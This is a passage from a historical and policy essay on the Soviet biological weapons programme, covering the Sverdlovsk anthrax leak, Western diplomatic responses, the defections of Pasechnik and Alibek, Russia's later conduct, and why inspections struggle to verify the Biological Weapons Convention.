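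The autopsies supported the map. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* reports that all 42 bodies had damage to the lymph nodes of the chest that is characteristic of inhaled anthrax. The photographs Meselson saw in 1986 had drawn attention to the intestines. Scientists had also rediscovered experiments from the 1950s which showed that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. Infected meat was therefore not needed to explain the late deaths, and the CIA had been right about the release but wrong about the second stage. The agency had also believed that the response was handled almost entirely by soldiers, which it took as a sign of a weapons accident, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical and public health work.

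The study established that the spores had come through the air from Compound 19 on 2 April, which proved the Soviet government's story false, but it did not show what the compound had been doing with them. Meselson put the release at no more than a gram, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American analysts thought it must have been pounds, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. Officials at the compound had told Russian journalists that they were only developing a vaccine, but Alibek said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The evidence that the plant was making weapons came mainly from insiders.

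### Why nobody made a formal complaint

State Department lawyers examined how the United States might bring formal charges. Wampler and Blanton's collection contains no paper explaining why the United States never did, so any explanation is partly inference.

The Soviet veto in the Security Council was the most obvious reason not to use Article VI, and Sims, writing in 2001, was not surprised that no one had used it. A veto would have had some propaganda value, but the American government could already accuse Moscow in public without giving the Soviets a chance to answer in the Council.

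The evidence was also hard to present. A complaint was supposed to include proof, but the American case relied on satellite images, intercepted messages and informants still living in the Soviet Union, and presenting all of it would have exposed some of those sources. If the United States had withheld the sensitive parts, it could have pointed only to an outbreak of a disease that everyone agreed was common in the region, and its own agencies had not agreed on what the outbreak proved.

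The Carter administration did not complain formally in 1980 partly because it still hoped the Senate would ratify SALT II, the second treaty limiting nuclear missiles. Muskie told Dobrynin that the Sverdlovsk question could affect ratification and that he preferred to settle it between the two governments. A public fight at the United Nations would probably have made the Senate less willing to approve another treaty with the Soviet Union. Concern about ratification explains less about the years after 1981, because the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating and still did not complain formally.

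Concern for the Convention may also have discouraged governments from making a complaint. If the first complaint ended in a veto, every government would see that the treaty could not be enforced against a major power. Soviet diplomats exploited this worry by treating each question as an attack on the treaty, and the American diplomat who received the March 1980 reply took care to deny any such intention. His denial shows that the accusation bothered him, but not that concern for the treaty prevented a complaint.

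American officials were open to international investigations in other cases. According to a statement to a U.S. Senate hearing in 1980, the State Department was seeking a UN inquiry into alleged chemical attacks. Such an inquiry would take place in the countries where the attacks were reported, while an inquiry into Sverdlovsk needed permission to enter a closed Soviet city.

### The meeting that nobody called

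The parties had another option. On 20 March 1980, the day Moscow sent its first reply, the review conference agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all members. The meeting would take place under Article V, so the Security Council had no part in it and no state could veto holding it. Muskie hinted at "possible multilateral action" that October, but the United States never requested a meeting.

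Sims considers this one of the great missed opportunities in the Convention's history. By 1981 the United States had got as far as it could in talks with Moscow alone, and he thinks a wider meeting might have broken the deadlock. Experts could also have discussed the other accusations of the time together: American charges about toxins, Cuba's claim that Americans had spread disease there, and Soviet complaints about American defensive research. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, add that technical talks can resolve a question before politicians commit to charges they would find hard to retract, a point illustrated by the yellow rain affair.

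The procedure for running such a meeting was still rudimentary in 1981, but Sims thinks the governments should have tried anyway. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) describes how the review conferences of 1986 and 1991 worked out the procedure.

A meeting may well have changed nothing. It could not have ordered the Soviet Union to open Compound 19, and Dobrynin had already refused even private talks between specialists. Governments eventually called two meetings about other allegations. In 1997 the parties could not agree unanimously on Cuba's complaint. In 2022 they considered Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records eight sessions, but the parties reached no consensus on the outcome.

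A meeting might even have helped the Soviet Union. Its doctors persuaded some well-informed American scientists in 1988, and they might also have persuaded delegates in 1981 who already distrusted American intelligence. That would have given the meat story some international credibility. If the Americans had also brought up yellow rain at the meeting, delegates would have heard their weakest evidence alongside their strongest.

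Meselson's experience suggests that experts could get more out of Soviet officials than diplomats could. In three days he obtained a much fuller account than the American embassy had received in six years. At a meeting, specialists from many countries might have asked to see tissue from the victims' chests, which later proved decisive, and Soviet officials would have struggled to explain a refusal as a defence against American propaganda. Sims is probably right that a meeting was worth trying, since the private protests were achieving so little. But a successful meeting would most likely have led the Soviets to admit that a military laboratory had released anthrax, and then to claim that the laboratory was working on a vaccine. Nobody at a meeting about Sverdlovsk would have had a reason to ask about Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad, which was then just starting work in earnest.

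## How was the violation exposed, and did exposure end it?

Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in October 1989, gave Western governments their first inside account of the Soviet programme. The United States and Britain pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private to close it, and he denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and banned the work. Biopreparat's institutes opened up and turned to civilian work, but Yeltsin left the programme's generals in their posts, and they kept foreigners out of the military institutes. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence what the military institutes have done since.

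### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik was 52 and ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad. On a trip to France to sign a contract for laboratory equipment, he went to the British embassy in Paris instead. He told the British officials who questioned him that thinking about the work had kept him awake.

Western analysts had spent the previous decade arguing about one military compound in Sverdlovsk. Pasechnik described a much larger organisation that operated behind a civilian front and employed scientists to engineer new strains. By his account, the whole effort was about ten times as large as Western intelligence had supposed. He had learned about institutes other than his own mainly through colleagues and Biopreparat's council, but he was the first witness from the programme's management.

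The debriefing took several months, and the British quietly shared the results with Washington. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989 but did not raise the subject. Soviet officials already expected questions. On 19 December one of them drafted a memorandum about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It survives in the papers of Vitaly Kataev, the Central Committee adviser. According to Hoffman, its author recorded a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes but hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

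### The private protests

On 14 May 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered the first joint protest to several officials, including Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister. Bessmertnykh noted their statement that they had information about a large, secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg dated the protest to mid-March in his testimony to Congress, but this is probably a slip, since Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum on the subject on 15 May, and Leitenberg himself counts the Western approaches from May.

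Two days after Zaikov's memorandum, Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, took the American secretary of state, James Baker, to a monastery in Zagorsk, the town where the Ministry of Defence had its virus institute. Baker gave him a short paper on what the United States knew while they were in the back of the limousine with only their interpreters. Baker recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out".

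Bush discussed the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. At the end of that month, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the denial that Shevardnadze took to his next meeting with Baker. Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs as "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive.

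Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen approaches between May 1990 and July 1991. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, made some of them, and their foreign ministers, ambassadors and other senior officials made the rest. The Americans repeatedly handed over versions of a CIA summary of Pasechnik's evidence. Gorbachev first said he would find out. He then denied that the Soviet Union had such weapons and added that he had heard the Americans did. The British were blunter than the Americans. If the Soviet records of the conversations are accurate, Bush weakened his case by telling Gorbachev he was not sure of the facts.

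### Why London and Washington kept quiet

The two governments told Moscow that they did not want a public discussion. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, the United States still accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention in a 1990 report to Congress and again at the 1991 review conference. But American officials had been making that accusation for years. The new evidence stayed private, and Pasechnik did not speak to the press until early 1993.

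Neither government wanted to weaken Gorbachev. They were negotiating with him over German unification and large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, and his opponents at home already accused him of conceding too much. A scandal about a secret weapons programme might have forced him from office, and would have made any new arms treaty harder to defend in the US Senate. The two governments may also have hoped he would find it easier to close the programme if he did not have to admit to it.

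Confronting Gorbachev privately let him deny everything with little risk, because neither the Soviet public nor most other governments knew what Bush and Thatcher had shown him. The private approach did not persuade him to close the programme, but it did lead to the first visits to Soviet sites, in January 1991, which he might have refused if the two governments had gone public.

### What the Politburo knew

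Leitenberg used papers from Kataev's collection, earlier than Hoffman's, to show that the Politburo was discussing biological weapons, under the name "special problems", by November 1986. The collection's catalogue, the Online Archive of California's *Kataev (Vitalii Leonidovich) papers, 1966-2001*, lists extensive material on eliminating chemical and biological weapons, so historians may still find more.

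The Politburo took up the subject in 1986 because the chemical weapons ban then being negotiated was likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet military sites, where they might come across biological weapons. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment for filling munitions within about eighteen months, while keeping the rest of the programme. But the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and according to Leitenberg, destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Advanced research continued, and officials expected some production to continue until mid-1991.

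The plan looks more like preparation for visitors than a decision to comply with the Convention. Laboratories and fermentation plants could pass as civilian or defensive, but a stockpile of filled weapons would have been impossible to explain. The Soviet Union would also have lost little by destroying its stocks, because it had designed its reserve factories to produce new ones within a year.

Zaikov wrote his three-page memorandum of 15 May 1990 at Gorbachev's request. He gave a selective history of the programme and claimed that the Americans had one too. Historians differ over how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear and says only that the memorandum informed him of some details. Leitenberg thinks the Politburo's papers prove "with absolute certainty" that he knew of an illegal offensive programme. Gorbachev led the Politburo when it discussed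 destroying the stocks, so he can hardly have believed that there were none, though he may not have known how large Biopreparat had become. Most of his denials came after the memorandum, when he could not plausibly claim ignorance.

### Why Gorbachev did not end the programme

Gorbachev agreed to destroy tens of thousands of tanks and whole categories of nuclear missiles, often against the Ministry of Defence's wishes, but he did not end the biological weapons programme. Leitenberg attributes this mainly to Gorbachev's political weakness in 1990 and 1991. The Warsaw Pact was breaking up, the Baltic republics were demanding independence, Moscow was short of food, and Yeltsin was challenging him for power. Gorbachev had turned for support to hardliners in the army and the KGB, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Military officials also habitually lied to him and the rest of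 the Politburo.

This explains the last two years better than the first few. Gorbachev was much stronger between 1986 and 1989, when the Ministry of Defence was missing the Politburo's deadlines for destroying the stocks, yet he does not seem to have enforced them. One likely reason is that he would have gained nothing in return. When he gave up missiles and tanks, he could point to American or NATO cuts, but the United States had already renounced biological weapons. Closing the programme openly would also have meant admitting that the Soviet government had lied since 1975, and that he had let the lie continue.

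There is some evidence that Gorbachev tried to shut the programme down. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that the military and Politburo leaders in charge of it thwarted his efforts. For example, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy head, says that in the spring of 1990 he drafted an order ending Biopreparat's weapons work and sent it up for Gorbachev's approval. When the decree came back, somebody had added a paragraph requiring the institutes to stay ready for future production. Alibek says he used the first part of the decree to start dismantling equipment, but his colleagues could cite the added paragraph to keep theirs.

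If the story is true, Gorbachev was willing to stop at least some of the work. But a leader who seriously wanted to close the programme could have used the Western protests as leverage against his generals. Gorbachev instead repeated their denials to Bush and Thatcher.

### The 1991 visits and Alibek's defection

After Shevardnadze's denial, the three governments negotiated for months before American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet officials denied everything during the visits, and the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived.

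The Soviet side insisted on seeing American sites in return. After the visit, its officials accused the Americans of continuing offensive work. Alibek, who was on the trip, concluded that there was no American programme, though he had heard for more than fifteen years that the Soviet programme was a response to one. In January 1992, soon after he returned, he protested against Russia's continuing weapons work and resigned from the army and Biopreparat. He moved to the United States with his family that October.

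Alibek knew far more than Pasechnik about production and about how Biopreparat worked as a whole. He broadly confirmed what Pasechnik had told the British about Biopreparat's size. He also told American officials that Russia was still running parts of the programme months after its new president had banned it.

### Yeltsin's decree

At the end of 1991, before the Soviet Union had formally dissolved, American officials gave Andrei Kozyrev, Yeltsin's foreign minister, a CIA memorandum on the programme. Yeltsin also received a good report on it from one of his deputies. But two of the programme's managers advised him to continue it: Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, and General Valentin Yevstigneev of the Ministry of Defence.

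Yeltsin privately told the American and British governments that Soviet leaders had lied to them. According to Leitenberg, American pressure forced him to say publicly that there had been an offensive programme. On 28 February 1992 he set up a commission to oversee chemical and biological disarmament, and on 11 April he signed a decree banning the work.

Yeltsin seems to have thought that a decree would be enough to end the programme. He promised Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, that he would abolish it and dismiss the officers who had run it. Leitenberg writes that he did neither, and that the officials who had advised him to continue it kept their jobs. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, many of them went on to control Russia's biological defence programme and the disarmament commission, so Yeltsin had asked the programme's own managers to find out whether it had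 stopped. The commission's chairman, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, publicly doubted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Leitenberg describes Yeltsin as inept and uninterested. That may be too harsh for early 1992, when he admitted more than any Soviet or Russian leader before or since and his government was dealing with economic collapse. The description fits his later conduct better. He complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he couldn't find out what was going on, but he did not replace those officials. James Goodby, an American ambassador who dealt with Moscow on disarmament, concluded that Yeltsin did not run his own government.

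### The Trilateral Process

By the late summer of 1992, another scientist from Pasechnik's old institute had defected, and the American and British governments believed the programme was still running. They sent a delegation to Moscow in September. Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation in a joint statement there, and said some work had continued until March 1992. It also agreed to open its biological facilities, including those of the Ministry of Defence, to visits. The agreement began the Trilateral Process of reciprocal visits and talks.

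The visits began with non-military sites. Tony Lloyd, a Foreign Office minister, told the UK Parliament in a written answer that officials visited four Russian facilities in all, on 5–16 October 1993 and 10–21 January 1994. The visits reinforced the American and British view of what the Soviet Union had been doing. Russian officials were then entitled to see sites in the United States and Britain. They used that right, and the talks about the next stage, to put off any visit to a Russian military institute.

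The Russian side first demanded that the three governments agree on a full set of rules and definitions before anyone entered a military site. It argued that the lack of such rules had led earlier visitors to make false accusations. The demand was reasonable in itself, because the visitors and their hosts had disagreed about what they were looking at. But negotiating definitions could take years, and the institutes stayed closed in the meantime. Russian diplomats sometimes agreed to points that the Ministry of Defence and arms industry officials later reversed.

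Russia also asked for access to American army and navy medical research laboratories, including those overseas. Soviet delegates had raised the overseas laboratories in October 1989 because they suspected that the United States was hiding a biological weapons programme there. The request was awkward to refuse because the three governments had promised reciprocity in their joint statement. British officials had opposed reciprocity from the start, partly, it seems, because it put all three governments under equal suspicion when only Russia had admitted a violation. The United States had accepted it, and might not have gained access to any Soviet site otherwise.

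President Clinton and his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, appealed to the Russian government without success, and Vice President Al Gore's regular meetings with the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, also produced nothing. In 1996 Yeltsin told Clinton that he did not want to hear about the issue again, and the process ended that year without any visits to the three main military institutes.

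Leitenberg says Russia destroyed the process. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also cites problems with the visits and the difficulty of keeping leaders interested when they had more urgent concerns. Both governments wanted Yeltsin to survive, as they had wanted Gorbachev to, and they were worried about nuclear weapons in four former Soviet republics. They might have got further if they had made loans or other agreements depend on access, though Yeltsin would still have had to make the army comply.

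### Biopreparat opens up

The institutes outside the Ministry of Defence changed much more. Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo, lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994. The bacteriological institute at Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, including 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the cuts to both Yeltsin's decree and Russia's economic weakness, but lack of money was probably the stronger cause, since Yeltsin's orders had so little effect on the army.

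Western governments worried that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills, so they helped fund the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It opened in August 1992 and gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. By early 1999 the centre had spent nearly $190 million, but biologists received only a small part. They worked on 4 per cent of its projects in 1996 and about 15 per cent in 1998, when they made up 1,055 of the 17,800 scientists with grants. Grants paid $400 to $700 a month, at a time when even senior scientists often did not receive their normal salaries of about $100.

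Some members of Congress objected that joint research on dangerous diseases could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Anne Harrington, the State Department official who coordinated the work, replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway and that it was better to have American scientists involved. Her argument has held up fairly well. The American and European programmes gave outsiders regular access to the Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture institutes, and Leitenberg accepts that this access provided assurance that the institutes were doing legitimate civilian work. Institutes that needed foreign grants had a reason to let foreigners in, which the military institutes lacked because they had their own budget.

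The feared exodus of weapons scientists did not happen either. About 300 former Biopreparat scientists had left the former Soviet Union by 1999, many of them for the United States and Europe. Iran tried hardest to recruit them, offering up to $5,000 a month, and Russian scientists told the *New York Times* in 1998 that at least five colleagues had gone there. Later counts put that number at ten or twelve, about half of them on short contracts and none from Biopreparat's four main institutes. Leitenberg concludes that virtually no proliferation took place.

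After more than thirty years, no foreign weapons programme is publicly known to have been built on Biopreparat's work. This may owe something to luck. Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's senior scientists, wrote that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow and received no reply. In 1997, UN inspectors in Iraq found papers about a Russian deal to sell the country a large fermentation vessel, and nobody established whether it had arrived. Other help may also be hard to detect, since counting scientists who emigrate is much easier than finding out whether someone has sold documents or given advice by e-mail.

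### Russia's position today

The three military institutes are at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). In December 1998, American and Russian officers agreed in principle to exchange visits to military biological defence sites, but Zilinskas found the institutes still closed to outsiders in 2016.

The Russian government has also withdrawn its 1992 admission. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law. This claim contradicts Russia's own declaration to the United Nations. It is the same "closed legend" that Biopreparat's more sceptical staff used to hear.

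American accusations have become firmer over the same period. Until 1995, the US government's yearly compliance reports credited Yeltsin with good intentions. In its 2005 report, the State Department stated that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme (Arms Control Association, 2005). It cited Moscow's refusal to provide information and the influential positions that former weapons officials still held. Russia's foreign ministry responded to one such report within a day, saying that the country strictly observed the Convention (RFE/RL). In April 2021 the State Department concluded that Russia was violating both Article I, which bans the weapons, and Article II, which requires their destruction (quoted in NDU Press, 2023).

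The April 2025 report repeated the charge, stating that the programme "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). In October 2024, the press had published satellite images of construction at Sergiyev Posad. New laboratories there could serve either offensive or defensive work, so their construction proves little by itself. Other military transparency has broken down too. The U.S. State Department (2025) also found in its April report that Russia had not given other European states its yearly data on conventional forces since December 2021.

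The State Department's 2005 reasons are grounds for suspicion, but they do not prove that Russia is making weapons. The US government may have better evidence that it has kept secret. Its record from the 1980s is mixed, since its agencies were wrong about yellow rain but also greatly underestimated the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also point to a list of military tasks that Putin published in 2012, which included weapons based on "genetic" principles. The word is alarming, and the Russian government had not explained it when Leitenberg testified two years later, but it is one item in a long list of speculative technologies. The strongest reason for concern is that Russia promised access to these institutes in 1992 and has never given it.

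Russia now makes its own accusations, which still centre on American-funded laboratories abroad. In June 2026 its defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claims about laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied the microbes behind plague, anthrax and other diseases. Public health laboratories study the same microbes, so the map is no better as proof of weapons work than the building at Sergiyev Posad. In September the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a mechanism under the Convention to assess scientific advances and check related research, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026).

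The United States and Russia were soon arguing about the unexplained death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia. Russia gave the United States little information about the death, and the State Department formally requested more, as Knox (2026) reported on 7 October in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*. The department also warned Moscow that its silence went against its international health obligations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Neither account connects the death with weapons.

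## Would inspections have caught it?

Inspectors would probably have noticed that some Soviet plants did not match their cover stories, but they would have struggled to prove that anyone was making weapons there. American and British experts visited seven Soviet and Russian sites between 1991 and 1994. They saw much that their hosts could not explain, but nothing conclusive. UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers and still needed about four years to get the government to admit it had a biological weapons program. Governments negotiated a system of checks for the Convention from 1995 until the United States rejected it in 2001, and they are still discussing verification.

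### Missile silos and fermenters

Some weapons are much easier to check than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why by rating 24 military technologies on two measures. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions need different development work, how states deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

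If banned and permitted activities look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe expect almost no arms control where both problems are severe, which they call the "dead zone".

Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets too. When the United States proposed a freeze on the missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres, so American analysts could tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed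 on limits.

Nothing similar happened with fermenters, the vessels in which industry grows microbes. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A satellite could photograph the plant at Stepnogorsk but could not show what it made. In peacetime, even an honest description of what the Soviet reserve factories were making would have sounded innocent.

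Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. That seems too early for the commercial half of their argument. By their own account, civilian uses multiplied only after scientists learned to modify organisms in 1973, and American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. Concern about company secrets can therefore explain little about why the drafters left out inspections in 1971, though it had a large effect on the talks of the 1990s.

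Chemical weapons are a harder case for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same ratings, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. They explain that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated, so a foreign inspector could learn little that would help a competitor. Biotechnology companies depended on new discoveries and fought inspections hard. This explanation is plausible, but it means the two ratings alone don't determine the outcome. Governments also had to persuade each industry to accept inspectors, and they succeeded only with the chemical industry.

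### The cost of letting inspectors in

A government that is complying with a treaty may still have good reason to keep inspectors out, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

They set this out in a model with two governments, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. In slightly simplified notation, the first government will keep its promise only if

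δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the agreement's benefit, which a cheater stands to lose. G is how much better off a government is with the new weapons than if caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the government gives to the future. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

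The inequality sets a minimum for τ. If cheating is tempting and likely to work, monitoring has to be good. But τ also has a maximum, because beyond some point the monitoring government learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both governments.

Biological weapons fit two of the model's assumptions badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone finds out as soon as a secret effort succeeds, so a government that cheats without being detected at first still eventually loses the benefits of the agreement. But the Soviet Union developed and stockpiled its agents for years without other governments knowing. If success can stay secret, a government loses those benefits only if its cheating is detected, so monitoring must be better than the formula suggests. The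 model also assumes that monitoring errs only by missing violations, but dual-use equipment can easily make an innocent government look guilty.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while protecting secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States wanted the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, but American officials later realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors into American factories on those terms. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a missile factory instead used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles.

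The Biological Weapons Convention bans work according to its purpose, which inspectors cannot measure the way they can measure a missile at a factory gate. To judge what a laboratory intends to do with a microbe, they would need to see records and talk to staff, and this would expose secrets. Some of those secrets would be military even in a country that was complying. For example, inspectors might learn which diseases an army could not yet protect its soldiers against, which could be useful to an attacker.

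### What visitors noticed at Soviet sites

David Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the visits to Soviet, Russian, American and British sites. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), he describes what the visitors saw and why it did not settle the question.

In January 1991 the visitors went to four Biopreparat institutes, which the two governments had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. Soviet officials had used the long negotiations over access to clean up and prepare cover stories, but the stories still had flaws.

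- At Obolensk, officials closed the plague laboratories and some test chambers to the visitors and said that quarantine rules required it. There were also arguments over access to a chamber built to withstand explosions.
- At Koltsovo, technical staff said that they were working on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, but could not properly explain why the institute had the virus.
- At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the managers said that similar test chambers were for agricultural projects. They described a set of enclosed milling machines as equipment for grinding salt.

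In November 1992 a Russian commission examined the Leningrad institute on Yeltsin's orders, with American and British observers. Kelly recalls that the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left frustrated.

The visits of October 1993 and January 1994 had better rules on paper. The visitors could give as little as 24 hours' notice, although they often announced a Monday visit on the Friday before. But they were allowed only four sites, and the Russian side defined a site by its legal ownership. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. To see one of these, they would have had to give up one of their other visits.

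Even so, the visitors found evidence at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk that did not fit ordinary civilian work: large production areas in reinforced buildings, safety barriers much stricter than the current work required, and space for lines to fill weapons. Kelly thought this confirmed Soviet violations after 1975 and showed that Pasechnik's account was accurate, but he also wrote that the visits had not produced a "smoking gun".

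The return visits show why physical evidence of this kind is hard to interpret. In December 1991 Soviet experts toured former American weapons sites and saw old storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict filling lines at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. They claimed, falsely, that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. To dismiss the claim, an outsider had to know that the lines had not run since 1969, and could not fully establish that from the buildings alone.

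Inspections can clear an innocent site if its managers cooperate. In March 1994 Russian experts visited Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool that they suspected of making anthrax. It had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors the access they asked for, and Kelly, at least, thought it had shown that it had never done banned work.

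Kelly's lessons from the visits are mostly about what inspectors need before they arrive. Russia never gave a full account of its old programme, so the visitors had to judge what they saw against intelligence. They knew from Pasechnik's evidence which buildings mattered and which explanations were false. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side in 1991, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived them. Without these two men, a visitor to Leningrad might well have believed the story about agricultural research.

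Kelly also found that limits on access increased suspicion. The two sides had agreed on "managed access", under which a host may hide some things to protect legitimate secrets. This works only if the host otherwise cooperates. In Russia, the visitors interpreted each restriction according to what they already believed. Western experts ended up disagreeing about whether the Russian programme was still running, dormant or no longer able to produce weapons.

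After a decade of inspecting weapons sites, he thought no procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. But he also wrote that secret violation was easy because the Convention had no verification. Both can be true, since inspections may make cheating harder without proving that a country has stopped.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq is the best test of what determined inspectors could do without a defector. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors could go anywhere at any time and inspect anything they considered relevant. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, warns that such powers are unlikely to be a model for other inspections, because the Council had imposed them on a defeated country.

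Iraq at first denied that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. Inspectors made their main advance by checking its purchases. In autumn 1994, according to FAS, they compared the equipment and growth media (nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes) that Iraq had acquired with the uses it had declared. About twenty tonnes of media were missing. Iraq said its hospitals had used them for diagnostic tests, but The Trench reports that the media were the wrong types for that purpose and the quantity was far too large. A former inspector told The Christian Science Monitor (*The inspections maze*) that no hospital anywhere could use twenty tons in a lifetime.

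The review also strengthened suspicions about Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made protein for animal feed. Some of its equipment had design features that made no sense for making feed. By then, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, the inspectors had firmly concluded that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong". In July 1995 Iraq, which wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, admitted that it had built Al Hakam to make biological warfare agents. But UNSCOM calculated that Iraq could have made several times as much agent as it now declared.

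On 8 August Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed much more, including that it had filled weapons with biological agents. It had already admitted producing the agents a month earlier, because the inspectors had caught it in a lie about its imports, but they had not yet established the full scale of the programme or that Iraq had turned the agents into weapons. Later writers have tended to give Kamil too much of the credit. Coe and Vaynman write that outsiders discovered most of the biological programme only after his defection, and Kelly says that Iraq denied everything until an important defector came forward.

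This kind of audit would have been much harder in the Soviet Union. Iraq bought its supplies abroad, so foreign governments and companies had records of them, and Iraq had few legitimate uses for so much growth medium. Biopreparat's factories supplied the Soviet Union with vaccines and antibiotics, so it could easily have explained twenty tonnes of medium as supplies for that work. Sanctions also penalized Iraq for lying to inspectors, whereas the Soviet Union could have vetoed any UN sanctions against itself.

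### From suspicion to proof

The Soviet and Iraqi cases suggest that competent inspectors can often tell when something is wrong with a site. It is much harder for them to show that its purpose is to make weapons, which is what the Convention requires for a violation.

Soviet officials had prepared for this difficulty, though not with inspectors in mind. If a visitor to one of the institutes had not believed the open legend, the managers could have fallen back on the closed one, that the work was defensive and therefore legal. To disprove that, the visitor would have needed a witness, the filled munitions held by the army, or the weapons documents held by the KGB.

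Interviews might not have helped much either. At Koltsovo, about thirty of the 4,200 employees were officially allowed to know the institute's purpose. If inspectors had picked twenty employees at random, they would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of including any of the thirty. Many other employees had guessed the truth, and the 1991 visitors did get an unguarded admission about smallpox. But a junior scientist's guess would have been weak evidence, and sharing it would have put the scientist at serious risk.

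Refusing inspections is not reliable evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq blocked inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet American officials took its continued obstruction as a sign that it was still hiding something. This mistake contributed to the invasion of 2003.

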